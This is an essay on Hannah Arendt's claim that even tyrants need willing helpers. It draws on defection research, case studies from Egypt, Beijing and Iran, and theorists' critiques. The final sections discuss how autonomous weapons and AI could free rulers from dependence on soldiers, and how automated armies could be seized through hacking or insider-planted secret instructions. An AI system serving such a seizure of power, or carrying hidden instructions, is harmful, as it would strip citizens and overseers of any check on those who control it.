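Arendt chose her cases, so they cannot show how often soldiers refuse or how much difference their refusal makes. Political scientists have since tried to measure both. They call such refusals defection, a term that covers everything from quietly avoiding duty to joining the other side.

The best-known study, Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), covers 323 major campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. They classified each campaign as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent and recorded whether it achieved its goal. About 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. They explain the difference partly by how soldiers respond, an explanation they first gave in a 2008 article with the same title. They argue that unarmed movements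 attract more people and are harder for troops to see as enemies, whereas an armed attack gives the government a reason to shoot back.

According to Peter Levine's notes on *Why Civil Resistance Works*, about 60 per cent of the larger nonviolent campaigns produced defections in the security forces. This strongly supports the view that soldiers respond to what they see in the street, though the forces did not defect in the other 40 per cent. Some of the difference between violent and nonviolent campaigns may also come from the situations in which people choose their tactics. Opponents of a harsh and stable dictatorship, for example, may take up arms because peaceful protest looks hopeless.

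Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, argued that earlier results were mixed because researchers had counted different acts as the same thing. They separated the forms of disloyalty and considered the consequences of each for a soldier. Nonviolent campaigns made soldiers more likely to shirk, speak in favour of the opposition or withdraw their support from the government. A soldier facing an unarmed crowd can shirk by arriving late or aiming high. Desertion and changing sides were more common in violent campaigns. This makes sense, because an armed rebellion makes it more dangerous to stay in the army and gives a deserter somewhere to go.

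Arendt's picture of weapons changing hands therefore describes only some of these acts, mostly ones in violent conflicts. When a government faces peaceful crowds, its troops are more likely to do nothing. The same researchers, with Tora Sagård, have published their data in *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (2026), so others can test the finding, though the records end more than a decade before the latest uprisings.

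*Divided loyalty* (Margulies and Johnson, 2025) found that conscript and volunteer armies were equally likely to respond to protests with violence. This counts against another common belief, that conscripts are less willing than professionals to shoot civilians because they come from the same families and neighbourhoods as the protesters. The study used daily records of events instead of whole campaigns, and covered more than 36,000 protest-day events between 1997 and 2015. Once a government had sent in the army, violence was quite likely whether the soldiers were conscripts or volunteers. Margulies and Emily Stranger summarise the results in Good Authority's *Why Iran's conscript army didn't side with protesters* (2026).

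The study found that governments with conscript armies were more likely to send them against protesters. This is the opposite of what we would expect if rulers kept unreliable conscripts in barracks, so that only the obedient ones appeared in the daily event records. A ruler could still pick his most loyal regiments, though, and the records would not necessarily show it.

How a ruler treats his officers also seems to affect the army's loyalty. Kara Kingma Neu (2021) analysed civil resistance campaigns against authoritarian governments from 1950 to 2011 and found that armies were more likely to be disloyal where the dictator had pushed officers out of government or taken personal control of the security forces. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* reports a similar argument by the political scientist Zoltan Barany, who thought that an army has little reason to fight for the ruler if other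 security forces have sidelined it, but a strong reason if it expects to lose its money and position after a revolution.

This evidence suggests that soldiers often decide based on what they think will happen to the army. Arendt wrote that obedience depends on opinion, and an officer protecting his budget does have an opinion about who should govern, but it may have nothing to do with what the public thinks.

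### Leaving a government that is already losing

All these studies have trouble separating cause from effect. Soldiers would rather not die for a government that is about to fall, so they tend to leave when they think it is losing. If a bankrupt dictatorship were going to collapse anyway, its soldiers would notice and go home, and a researcher would later find that defection had come shortly before the collapse. The order of events therefore doesn't show whether defection caused the collapse.

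Syria shows how strong this effect can be. Many soldiers deserted Bashar al-Assad's army after 2011, but enough fought on, with Russian and Iranian help, to keep him in office for thirteen years. When rebels attacked again in late November 2024, his allies were busy elsewhere. His units abandoned their positions one after another, and he fled in less than two weeks. In that time his soldiers had stopped believing he would win, though their opinion of him had probably not changed much.

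Christoph Dworschak's 2020 study, *Jumping on the bandwagon*, focuses on such expectations. Dictators often divide their forces into rival organisations so that no single commander can overthrow them. Previous research had found that this makes defection more likely, because it creates grievances and makes soldiers harder to supervise. Dworschak found that defection becomes less likely, however, when a government sets up separate units so that each can specialise in a task, such as riot control. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* explains that the structure of the forces affects which side soldiers expect to win, and therefore whether they join the uprising.

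This creates a more serious difficulty for Arendt than the statistical one. She says that soldiers obey because of opinion, and she treats opinion as a form of support. But a soldier may obey only because he expects the others to obey. If they all think this way, an army in which almost everyone despises the ruler can go on shooting for him. Arendt is right that a command is not enough by itself, since the soldiers' obedience depends on what they believe, but it doesn't follow that they consent.

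### Cairo in 2011 and Beijing in 1989

Egypt is the obvious case of a government that fell after its army refused to act against protesters. The protests began on 25 January 2011, and the police lost control of central Cairo three days later. The timeline in *The Arab Spring* (2012), a mathematical study of the revolutions in Tunisia and Egypt, dates the army's refusal to 1 February. Hosni Mubarak, who had ruled for almost thirty years, resigned on 11 February.

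On the day the army refused, President Obama also withdrew his support for Mubarak, and the government's major internet disruptions ended. No one can say exactly how much the soldiers contributed to Mubarak's fall. Still, it is hard to see how he could have stayed in power without them once the police had gone.

The generals of the Egyptian army that refused kept their troops and tanks and took over the government themselves, so the army was not disintegrating in the way Arendt described. Two years later, as openDemocracy's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* recounts, they responded to new protests by forcing out the elected president, Mohamed Morsi. Security forces then killed at least 800 people while clearing his supporters from a square in Cairo. Egypt fits the pattern reported in *Under pressure?*, a 2025 conference paper on defections during mass protests. Defections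 by military leaders more often brought abrupt regime change, while defections by civilian leaders were more likely to bring democratic reform.

China's leaders also faced a refusal twenty-two years earlier, but it did not save the protesters. They declared martial law in Beijing on 20 May 1989, after weeks of demonstrations in Tiananmen Square. Crowds blocked the roads, brought food to the first troops to arrive and argued with them, and the army pulled the troops back. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, had already refused to lead his men into the city. A military court later sentenced him to five years in prison.

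After he refused, other officers took command of his army, and on the night of 3 June its soldiers shot their way into the city from the west, killing many people around Muxidi. The leadership had brought in about 200,000 troops from different parts of the country. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to several thousand.

Xu was not the only one to resist. Some units stopped on the way, and the army's political chief, Yang Baibing, reportedly said afterwards that about 1,400 soldiers had thrown away their weapons and run. But that would be fewer than one in a hundred. Unlike Mubarak, Deng Xiaoping faced scattered individuals whom he could replace. Arendt would have said that Xu's courage had so little effect because he acted alone. She thought that even the strongest individual is no match for an organised group, which in this case was the army.

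### Iran in January 2026

The largest recent test of this view began on 28 December 2025, when shopkeepers in Tehran went on strike over the currency's collapse. By 9 January people were protesting in all 31 of Iran's provinces, and many were calling for the end of the Islamic Republic. The authorities cut off the internet, and security forces fired live ammunition into the crowds, most heavily on 8 and 9 January. The government later acknowledged 3,117 deaths. The Human Rights Activists News Agency had documented 7,015 by early February, and some local health officials thought about 30,000 people had died. The protests had largely stopped by the middle of January.

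Iran's government avoided depending on conscripts to suppress protests, as Good Authority explains. Iran has universal conscription for men and, by most accounts, a deeply unpopular government, so mass defection would have been likely if conscripts tended to side with their neighbours. The state mostly kept the regular army, the Artesh, away from the crowds and used it to secure certain locations. The Revolutionary Guards, created after the 1979 revolution to protect the new regime, have their own domestic militia, the Basij. Its members often join through the personal networks of intelligence officials and undergo intense political training. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, names the Basij and special police units as the forces Iran normally uses against protesters. There were also reports that the government had brought in militiamen from Iraq, who had no ties to the protesters.

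Some men did refuse. A member of the Guards told The Media Line through an intermediary that he had stopped reporting for work on 8 January. He had expected a harsh crackdown and knew of shoot-to-kill orders, but the level of violence still shocked him. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post said the Guards' leaders took the danger of refusals seriously enough to threaten their own ranks in public, but concluded that the forces had remained broadly loyal and that the refusals had not prevented the massacre. *Is Iran at a Tipping Point?*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI, found few credible signs of high-level defection in January and little evidence that the government had needed its elite units much.

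A harder test came in February, when Israeli and American airstrikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. If soldiers abandon a government when it looks weak, they had good reason to do so then. But the Journal of Democracy reported no significant defections from the Guards or the military leadership, and noted that government supporters were rallying every day. Iran International, an opposition broadcaster, said that officers who sympathised with the protesters might still do nothing, because the regular army would risk turning on the government only if it believed it could defeat the Guards and survive the fall of the Islamic Republic.

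By October, Reuters' *Iran's wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) described the fiercest repression in decades. State media broadcast confessions and news of executions, and many Iranians said people were too frightened to protest. *Iran Executes Protest Detainees as Death Sentences Mount* (Rad, 2026) cites a rights group's count of at least 121 people sentenced to death over the January protests. Despite the fear, new protests broke out on 17 November.

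### How many soldiers a ruler needs

Iran's internal security forces have between 800,000 and a million members, or about one Iranian in a hundred. Most of them did not have to shoot anyone in January. The leadership in Beijing needed only the units that would advance, and could do without a general. A ruler therefore needs only enough soldiers to carry out the violence, which may be a small fraction of those he has.

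The number of loyal soldiers a government needs depends partly on what the other soldiers do. A soldier who stays at home reduces the government's forces by one. A soldier who changes sides also adds one to the opposition, and may bring weapons with him, such as a tank. This is why Maléter mattered more in Budapest than Xu did in Beijing, although Xu held a much higher rank. The shirking that Dahl and her colleagues associate with peaceful protest must therefore be very widespread to bring down a government. It was widespread enough in Hungary's army in October 1956 because the secret police were too few to replace the army. Moscow then sent enough soldiers to do so.

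The number of men a ruler needs also depends on how much violence he will accept. Arresting a crowd of ten thousand takes thousands of policemen, but a few hundred men with automatic rifles can disperse it if they are prepared to kill. A ruler who doubts his troops' loyalty therefore has a reason to be more brutal, because he then needs fewer of them.

Needing helpers is therefore very different from needing popular support, but Arendt tends to treat them as the same. In a single paragraph she moves from soldiers who refuse orders to the conclusion that all "civil obedience" is an outward sign of support and consent. The Hannah Arendt Center's commentary on that paragraph applies it to the unrest in Ferguson and Baltimore, where young people defied curfews in front of police with military-grade equipment. Many residents no longer obeyed the police, but the officers themselves kept obeying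 orders.

Arendt could connect public support with the army's obedience if soldiers generally shared the opinions of the people they policed. Sometimes they do, as in Budapest, and then a government that loses the public soon loses its army too. But the evidence on conscripts suggests that this is unreliable, and rulers work hard to prevent it by recruiting loyalists, keeping them apart from the public and bringing in troops from far away. Arendt's own example of the slaveholders, who controlled a larger population through solidarity with one another, shows that a ruling group can do without the consent of the people it rules.

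Her claim that rulers need helpers has held up much better. All of these rulers needed people willing to carry out the violence, and those who lost too many of them fell or had to be rescued by a foreign army. But a loyal minority of perhaps one person in a hundred can be enough, even if most of the other ninety-nine want the ruler gone.

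## The view that violence can rule without support

It seems odd to say that Iran's government rests on power if one loyal Iranian in a hundred can hold down the other ninety-nine. Several of Arendt's critics blame this on how she used the word "power", which she reserved for people who act together. They argue that this usage makes it harder to see what rulers do to everyone else. Few of them discuss robot soldiers, but if they are right, her claim that violence depends on power may rest more on her definitions than on facts about soldiers and police.

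### Power over other people

In *Power*, first published in 1974, the political theorist Steven Lukes starts from the idea that one person, A, significantly affects another, B. He says A exercises power over B when A affects B against B's interests. He admits that every definition of power depends on the values of whoever proposes it, and he calls Arendt's "rationally defensible" but thinks his own is more useful.

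Lukes discusses Arendt alongside Talcott Parsons, an American sociologist. Parsons tied power to collective goals and would not call a bare threat a use of power. Lukes complains that Parsons removes coercion and exploitation from the subject "by definitional fiat". He thinks Arendt's definition has a similar effect, because it covers power *to* do something and ignores power *over* somebody. Most people who study power want to know how some people get others to comply against their will, and her definition leaves this out.

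Lukes exaggerates when he says that conflict disappears altogether from Arendt's account. Her slaveholders are in conflict with their slaves, and she explains their domination by the masters' solidarity. Lukes also objects that anything Arendt wants to say about cooperation can be said in his vocabulary, which uses "influence" instead of "power" when people affect each other without a conflict of interests.

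In Lukes's terms, "Tyranny is the most violent and least powerful form of government" means that tyrants coerce many people and have few willing supporters, which hardly anyone would dispute. Arendt's claim about helpers means that nobody can coerce a whole population unless some other people willingly help him. That could turn out to be false, so it isn't just a matter of wording. Lukes may have given good reasons to drop Arendt's definition, but they don't refute this causal claim.

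Keith Breen makes a related objection in *Violence and Power* (2007). Weber and other realists had equated politics with domination. Breen argues that Arendt responded by redefining politics as a kind of friendship, entirely opposed to violence, and that this made her account as one-sided as theirs.

### Bargains and manufactured opinions

Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) was a German philosopher whom a former foreign minister called "almost the state philosopher of democratic Germany", according to Thesis Eleven's *Jürgen Habermas (1929-2026)* (2026). He took more from Arendt than Lukes did. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Habermas on Arendt's Conception of Power* (2013) explains that he valued her attention to where power comes from, whereas Weber had focused on individuals pursuing fixed goals. Jeffrey Flynn describes how Habermas later reworked her idea as "communicative power", from which he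 derived all political power in a democracy.

In his 1977 essay *Hannah Arendt's Communications Concept of Power*, Habermas nevertheless thought she had left out strategic action. Strategic action means getting one's way against other people by anticipating what they will do, as parties do in an election or generals in a campaign. Habermas thought Arendt explained how power arises but said little about how people compete for it or keep it. He also thought she was wrong to group strategic action with violence and the use of tools, and an essay on the website E-International Relations makes the same criticism.

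This is a serious gap, because most of the rulers in the previous section were holding on. A dictator who sets up one militia to watch another is neither shooting its members nor persuading them as equals. Arendt's account of de Gaulle and his generals has the same difficulty. She writes that he needed "support, not obedience", and that he got it through concessions. If so, he traded for it, and an amnesty was part of the trade.

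Arendt never says whether bought support counts as power. If it does, a dictator with enough oil money can have plenty of power without anyone agreeing with him. If it doesn't, soldiers who serve only for their pay help him without giving him power, and Arendt can't conclude that a ruler needs power from the fact that he needs helpers. Counting bought support as power does less damage to her argument, since the soldiers do act together, but then "power" has little to do with citizens deliberating in public.

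In *Habermas y el concepto de poder en la obra de Arendt*, Kenney (1991) argues that Habermas's interpretation of Arendt rests on fundamental misunderstandings. Bernstein also stresses that debate, as Arendt understood it, can be combative and need not end in consensus, though this view of debate still leaves no obvious place for bribery.

Lukes also argues that the people in charge may prevent complaints by shaping what others notice and want, so silence does not prove consent. Arendt doubted that anyone could do this through television or advertising in a free society, and she thought the student rebellion had shown the limits of manipulation. But in the same sentence she allowed that "deliberate, organized misinformation" can form people's opinions arbitrarily. A dictator who controls the news can therefore create some of the opinion on which his government rests. He would still depend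 on it, but his subjects would have less control over him than Madison's line suggests.

### How violence can hold a group together

Menge (2019), in *Violence and the materiality of power*, accepts that power and violence differ but denies that they are opposites. He finds two main reasons behind Arendt's view. The first is that violence involves no speech, so it cannot create the conversations through which people plan together. The second is that people who rely on violence tend to think only about means, until the means determine the ends. Menge replies that even if violence cannot produce power by itself, it may still help produce it.

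He supports this by arguing that material things, including walls, roads, weapons and injured bodies, affect who can act with whom and help an arrangement last after the people who made it have left. The French philosopher Michel Foucault similarly analysed how public torture helped to build a particular social order. Menge thinks that Arendt's account makes it hard to explain how racist violence continues to affect who has power in modern democracies.

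Arendt's own footnote on slavery supports him. In it she cites the Greek writer Xenophon, who thought the chief merit of a city was that its citizens served as bodyguards to one another against slaves and criminals. The citizens had a strong reason to stick together because they lived in fear of the people they held by force. Their solidarity was power in Arendt's sense, but violence had helped to create it.

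Fanon claimed that fighting binds people into a whole. Arendt agrees that the bond exists and even calls it stronger than friendship, but she denies that it can found a political community, because it lasts only while its members are in immediate danger. Her claim about how long the bond lasts is empirical, and she provides some evidence against it herself when she notes that violent groups often make a recruit do something irrevocable before they admit him, so that he cannot return to ordinary life.

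Such a man may stay loyal long after the fighting stops, because he would face prison or revenge if his side lost. Policemen who have fired on a crowd may stay loyal for much the same reason. This may be one reason Iran's Guards held together in February 2026, although nobody has shown that it was.

Frazer and Hutchings (2008) compare Arendt and Fanon in *On politics and violence*. They think Arendt was right to reject Fanon's picture of violence as an organic force, a natural energy that flows through a people. But they find him more perceptive than her about violence as something people do with, and to, human bodies.

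### Definition or finding

Whether violence can create power depends partly on what "power" means. A robber can take your money, but he can't force you to give him a present, because money handed over at gunpoint isn't a present. If power means willing cooperation, violence can't create it for the same reason, and this follows from the definition, not from historical evidence.

But violence can also lead to willing cooperation later. William of Normandy conquered England in 1066 and devastated the north to keep it, yet within a few generations his successors had English subjects who would fight for them. Arendt could reply that the later cooperation created the power and the conquest merely came before it, as labour pains come before a birth. If she gave this answer in every such case, however, no case could count against her, and her statement that violence is "utterly incapable" of creating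 power would follow from her definitions.

Arendt's claim that power takes precedence over violence is causal, because she allows an exception for robot soldiers, and no machine could make a definition false. The Hannah Arendt Center also reads the passage causally, taking it to mean that robot soldiers could free rulers from their basic dependence on their citizens' support. That reading goes further than the passage, where Arendt mentions only secret police and informers as supporters.

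The exception therefore makes it possible to sort her statements by asking which of them an army of robots could make false.

| Arendt's statement | Could robot soldiers make it false? |
|---|---|
| Power belongs to a group, never to an individual (p. 44) | No, because this is a definition |
| Violence cannot create power (p. 56) | No, unless forced cooperation counts as power |
| Even a tyrant needs helpers (p. 41) | Yes |
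| No government has ever relied on violence alone (p. 50) | Yes, from then on |
| When power and violence occur together, power predominates (p. 52) | Yes, if a ruler had supporters but no longer needed them |
| Violence can always destroy power (p. 53) | No, since robots would make this easier |
| Victory by violence costs the victor some of his own power (p. 53) | Yes, if he had no power to lose |

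Critics who attack Arendt's definitions are mostly concerned with the top two rows. The robot-soldier argument depends on the middle three.

### What Arendt concedes

Arendt concedes so much about what violence can do that it takes some work to see what remains of her rule. She says that violence can always destroy power, and that the outcome of a direct clash between them is "hardly in doubt". Her textbook case is Czechoslovakia, which the Soviet Union and several of its allies invaded on the night of 20 August 1968 to end the reforms of the party leader, Alexander Dubček. People took down street signs to confuse the troops, argued with tank crews in Russian and kept radio stations on the air from hidden studios.

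The resistance had some success. Moscow could not immediately find enough collaborators to form a new government, and had to send Dubček, whom its troops had arrested, back to Prague. But in April 1969, after Arendt had published the magazine version of her essay, Gustáv Husák replaced Dubček and reversed the reforms. Officials called the new order "normalisation", and Communist rule lasted another twenty years.

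This roughly fits what Arendt says about conquest. She writes that an invader needs some local support, and so will immediately try to set up a "Quisling" government, named after the Norwegian who collaborated with Hitler. Husák's government provided that support. But she also says that a conqueror can easily dominate a country whose government is impotent and whose people are not used to exercising political power. So most of the conquered population may contribute nothing to the power behind the violence.

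Arendt concedes even more when she says that Gandhi's campaign would have ended in massacre under Stalin or Hitler. She writes that England had "good reasons" for restraint, and says the same of France in Algeria, even though the French army tortured prisoners there. Gandhi's followers would have been just as numerous and well organised against Stalin. On this account, the outcome depended on what the rulers were prepared to do, so the power of the ruled did not decide it.

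Bernstein points to an exception that Arendt had praised in *Eichmann in Jerusalem*. When the Nazis tried to deport the Jews of Denmark in 1943, Danes warned them, hid them and took them to Sweden in fishing boats. Arendt thought students of politics should read the story to learn how much nonviolent action could achieve against a far better-armed opponent. So resisting Hitler without weapons did not always end in "massacre and submission".

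The Danish case is a limited reply, because the rescue saved several thousand people but did not end the occupation, and Sweden was only a short boat trip away. The rescue also depended partly on German officials, who Arendt believed had lost some of their ruthlessness after living among the Danes and no longer carried out orders reliably. If she was right, Danish resistance worked partly by changing these officials' minds, which it could not have done with robots.

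A lone machine gunner can hold hundreds of people at bay, which is harder to reconcile with a rule about numbers. But he can do so only for a while. Keeping one gun manned around the clock takes four men working 42 hours a week each, and somebody has to bring them food and ammunition. One person can win a confrontation, but to govern a city he would need colleagues, and he would have to trust them not to turn the gun on him.

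Arendt also seems to contradict herself about terror. On page 50 she says that even a totalitarian ruler needs a base of power in his secret police. Five pages later she says that terror begins when violence has destroyed "all power", and that power disappears "entirely" when terror reaches its height and the police state turns on its own executioners. One way to reconcile these passages is to say that terror first destroys every organisation except the ruler's own, then attacks that one too, and cannot continue for long afterwards. She thought Stalin's successors ended his terror because they saw that it would paralyse the country. On this reading, a government might briefly exist without power but could not last.

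A ruler can do without the population's support but still needs willing helpers. This narrow rule survives these concessions, and the record of defections already supported it. Arendt's critics have not produced a counterexample, though most of them were not looking for one.

### Bernstein's defence

Bernstein acknowledges that power and violence rarely occur in pure form, but he tells critics who find the distinction too sharp that its sharpness is the point. Arendt's friend Karl Jaspers had often accused her of exaggerating. She replied in 1952 that thought exaggerates by nature and called her supposed exaggerations "products of dissection". An anatomist separates organs that only work together in a living body to see what each one does.

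Bernstein wants readers to see the rare occasions when people without weapons or official positions organise themselves, such as the councils that Hungarians set up in 1956. Someone who thinks of politics only as a contest over who rules whom may notice the crowds and the shooting but miss the councils. This is a good answer to Lukes's complaint that Arendt departs from normal usage, since it gives her a reason to do so, but a weaker answer to his suggestion that she could have made the same observation in plainer words.

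Bernstein's best argument is about founding a state. He contrasts Arendt's account of the American Revolution with the old idea that every political order begins with a crime, as Rome supposedly did when Romulus killed Remus. The Americans needed a war to end British rule, but they got their constitution by arguing, compromising and voting. Bernstein applies the same distinction to the invasion of Iraq, where American leaders assumed that removing Saddam Hussein would lead to political freedom.

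Bernstein admits that Arendt idealised the American founding. The founding also left slavery in place, so violence continued within the new republic as well as preceding it. But Bernstein claims only that violence cannot bring about a revolution by itself, and Arendt's critic Menge agrees that violence alone never generates power. They disagree about whether violence only removes the old order or also becomes part of the new one. Slavery makes Menge's view, that it becomes part of the new order, more convincing for the United States, though Bernstein is right that an army alone could not have written the constitution.

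Bernstein also credits Arendt with foresight. In an essay on Hungary published in 1958, she wrote that the danger signs for the Soviet system pointed to "a sudden and dramatic collapse" rather than gradual normalisation. Communist governments fell across eastern Europe in 1989, and Adam Michnik, a leader of the Polish opposition, had read her work in prison. The prediction was impressive, but it took three decades to come true, and by then the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had decided not to send tanks. The events of 1989 show how quickly such governments could fall without Soviet soldiers behind them, but they are weaker evidence of what would have happened if the soldiers had come.

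*Hannah Arendt's Critique of Violence* (Finlay, 2009) argues that Arendt's distinction between justification and legitimacy does not adequately answer Fanon or Georges Sorel, a French theorist of the general strike. A revolutionary can agree that violence needs a justification and then say that his goal is very near. Bernstein objects to Arendt's remark that no one questions violence in self-defence. He argues that governments abuse that excuse, and he thinks the United States was using something like it to justify its drone strikes.

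Bernstein does not really answer Habermas. He concedes that Arendt never worked out how the spirit of a revolution could survive in everyday politics, and adds that nobody else has either. Most of the bargaining happens in everyday politics, including the bargaining that keeps officers loyal.

His defence also fails to answer the causal objection. A dictator who only wants to stay in office may not care that violence cannot found a free republic. Arendt does argue that winning by violence weakens the winner. She feared that governments would bring home the methods they used abroad, and her example is the gas that the authorities used at Berkeley after the army had used it against guerrillas in Vietnam. But she says the damage is greatest for a country with constitutional government. A tyrant with few supporters has less power to lose, and the push-button ruler would have none.

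## The view that machines are ending rulers' dependence on soldiers

Arendt's critics gave reasons to doubt her definitions, but they did not find a ruler who managed without helpers. Other writers agree that no ruler has done so yet, but think machines are about to make it possible. Two of them, Roger Berkowitz and Grégoire Chamayou, start from her sentence about robot soldiers. The rest reach a similar conclusion without relying on her, from human rights law, military strategy or research on the risks of AI.

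### Arendt's readers on drones

Berkowitz, who directs the Hannah Arendt Center at Bard College, quoted the passage in *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), an essay for the center's journal, Amor Mundi. American drones were then killing suspected militants in several countries, and General Stanley McChrystal, among others, regarded them as new tools for the old activity of war. Berkowitz thought they might change the relationship between violence and politics. He called drones prototypes and even "embodiments" of Arendt's robot soldiers, and argued that they threatened to end the dependence of "even the most lonely tyrant" on people who will do his bidding.

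"Embodiments" was too strong a word in 2013. A Predator drone had no pilot on board, but its crew on the ground could refuse to fire. Berkowitz's argument works better as a forecast of where the technology was going.

*Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination* (2022) uses the same sentence from Arendt to introduce a text by the investor George Soros. Soros thought AI was morally neutral in theory but in practice especially good at producing instruments of control, which help repressive governments. He mentioned the use of personal data to control the public during the coronavirus pandemic. This is surveillance rather than armed force, but software that reads messages and recognises faces could replace a ruler's informers even if his police remained human.

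Chamayou, a French philosopher, gave the passage more prominence by placing it at the head of the last chapter of *A Theory of the Drone* (2013), which appeared in Spanish as *Teoría del dron* (2019). There he imagines a conversation during the revolution of July 1830 in Paris. The Duke of Angoulême, the king's son, tells his aide to have the barricades destroyed. Insurgents are defending them, so the duke orders the National Guard to fire on the insurgents. The Guard refuses. He orders the army to fire on the Guard, and the army refuses too. He then orders that the army be fired on, but nobody is left to do it.

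Like Arendt's argument, the joke depends on the fact that rulers need their subjects' help. Chamayou also finds this idea in Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century writer who asked where a tyrant gets all the eyes he spies with, if not from his own subjects. A state that relies on its subjects' eyes and arms can lose them if the subjects refuse to serve, and robots would remove that dependence.

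Chamayou thinks the danger of robot soldiers is that they will never disobey, whereas science fiction films usually warn that they will. He was answering the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who had argued that robots could behave better in battle than human soldiers because they feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge. Chamayou replied that Arkin had overlooked something else robots would lack, the capacity to refuse an order. Arkin wanted to install software that would block unlawful attacks, but the robot's owner can remove or rewrite it.

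### Wars abroad

Berkowitz's 2013 essay moves within a few paragraphs from a tyrant who no longer needs secret police to American drone strikes that hardly affect Americans. These are different problems. Soldiers can refuse to fight a foreign war, to shoot their fellow citizens or to join a coup, and machines would affect each kind of refusal differently.

In a foreign war, civilians' refusal matters too. Immanuel Kant argued that citizens would hesitate to approve a war if they had to fight in it, whereas a monarch could start one as lightly as he would arrange a hunting party. Chamayou points out that Kant did not consider what would happen if a government could send somebody else. By the late nineteenth century, Britain was sending Indian troops. J. A. Hobson, a critic of imperialism, wrote in 1902 that this spared the British public the burden of military service but made wars more frequent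 and more barbarous, because fewer English lives were at stake. Lord Salisbury had similarly complained that having soldiers in India whom Britain did not have to pay for tempted it to fight small wars.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, applies much the same reasoning to robots. Leaders might be less reluctant to go to war if their own troops were in less danger. Benjamin Friedman, whom Chamayou quotes, calls this ordinary price theory, since people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. A government may prefer machines even where soldiers would fight better, accepting a lower chance of winning in return for a much lower cost.

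Chamayou admits that the risk to citizens' lives did not reliably prevent wars, as the First World War shows. But, following the sociologist Beverly Silver, he argues that the need for mass armies gave ordinary people leverage over their governments, which they used to obtain social benefits. The writer Barbara Ehrenreich, for example, traces American welfare payments to pensions introduced because of the Civil War. After Vietnam, the United States ended conscription and spent more on contractors and long-range weapons, so it had less need to bargain with the families who had supplied its soldiers. According to *The Drone Penal Colony*, a journal essay on his book, Chamayou considers the effect on "the State's relation to its own subjects" much more important than the violation of other countries' airspace.

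The argument about foreign wars is plausible, and it does not depend on fully autonomous weapons. It is also the furthest from Arendt's exception, because a president who bombs another country with drones still depends on voters, taxpayers and officials, and has lost only one of his reasons to listen to them.

### Repression at home

Human Rights Watch comes much closer to Arendt in a short passage about autocrats. It says that "even the most hardened troops can eventually turn on their leader" if he orders them to fire on their own people. A leader with fully autonomous weapons would not have to fear this, because the weapons would not identify with their victims. In the report's example of a child pointing a gun, a robot might shoot the child, perhaps lawfully, while a soldier might think of his own children and try to capture the child instead.

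Robots would also prevent refusal from spreading, because a robot that breaks down does not encourage the others to stop. Chamayou discusses Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer in the First World War who had a lone enemy soldier in his sights and found that he could not shoot a man in that way. Lussu told the comrade beside him and asked whether he would do it, and the comrade said he wouldn't either. For Chamayou, asking the question is the first step from a private scruple to a shared, political refusal. Something similar must have happened in Budapest in 1956, where soldiers could see others handing over their rifles.

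*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how AI could erode people's influence over their institutions, describes two ways in which security forces restrain a government. They can refuse particular orders, individually or as an organisation. They can also overthrow the government, or stand aside while others do, so it has to avoid doing too much harm to them or to the part of the population they come from. AI could weaken both restraints by automating the forces. AI could also improve surveillance enough for the government to stop protests before they grow.

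The threat of overthrow can restrain a ruler even when no soldier disobeys. A ruler who is afraid of his army pays it well and hesitates to attack the towns where its soldiers grew up. Habermas accused Arendt of leaving out this kind of bargaining. It also protects some civilians, but a ruler with obedient machines could stop doing it.

Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, expect authoritarian governments to want military AI partly because their own soldiers may one day challenge them. They offer no evidence of such plans, and they are trying to persuade the United States to lead in developing these weapons. Still, the motive is easy to believe, because rulers already go to great trouble to avoid depending on soldiers they do not trust. Iran, for example, kept its regular army away from the crowds.

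Robots would probably have made little difference to the outcome in Iran in January 2026, because the security forces stayed broadly loyal. They would matter more to rulers who cannot find enough loyal men, such as the Hungarian government in October 1956 or Mubarak after his army refused to act. Governments like these, whose collapse supports Arendt's rule, are the ones that robots could save.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) focuses more on the people facing the weapons. It expects police forces as well as armies to use them, and warns that the threat alone could frighten people away from protests, especially under abusive governments. Human police frighten people too, but people who know they will face machines have no reason to try arguing with them. The crowds in Beijing in May 1989 argued with the soldiers, and for a time it worked.

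All these arguments depend on the machines obeying. *Losing Humanity* says that robots would have to follow orders "no matter how inhumane they were", yet it also argues that neither commanders nor programmers could fully predict or control what an autonomous weapon does. A weapon could fit both descriptions if it never refused an order but often made mistakes. Such a weapon might kill the ruler's supporters or guards, so it would not be the "perfect" tool of repression that the report describes.

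Later writers state the condition more openly. Kulveit and colleagues say that AI systems would not challenge a government's authority "if successfully controlled". In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on the dangers of very rapid technological progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe a dictator whose AI is aligned with his commands. They also write that there is no widely agreed solution to the problem of aligning and controlling advanced AI. But a dictator might not need advanced AI. A drone that recognises a face and fires has no aims that could conflict with his, though it could do much less for him than a policeman.

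### Coups

Soldiers who refuse orders can protect a government as well as bring it down. If the French generals who seized Algiers in 1961 had commanded machines, de Gaulle's appeal to the conscripts to disobey would have been useless.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that automated armies could make coups more likely. Plotters would no longer have to win over thousands of soldiers if they could take control of the software, for example by hacking it or by getting an insider to add secret instructions. The plotters might be foreign enemies, employees of the company that built the army, or people already in office, in what political scientists call a self-coup. They also suggest that a leading technology company might build an automated army from scratch. In a note, they add that cyberattacks would be particularly attractive to a country's enemies, since a successful attacker could use the army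 as well as disable it.

Hill and Gerras say almost the opposite, that autonomous weapons appeal to dictators because they reduce the risk of a coup. Both claims could be true. If robots replaced soldiers, fewer officers would be in a position to attempt a coup, but anyone who gained access to the controls, for example with a stolen password, would need far fewer accomplices.

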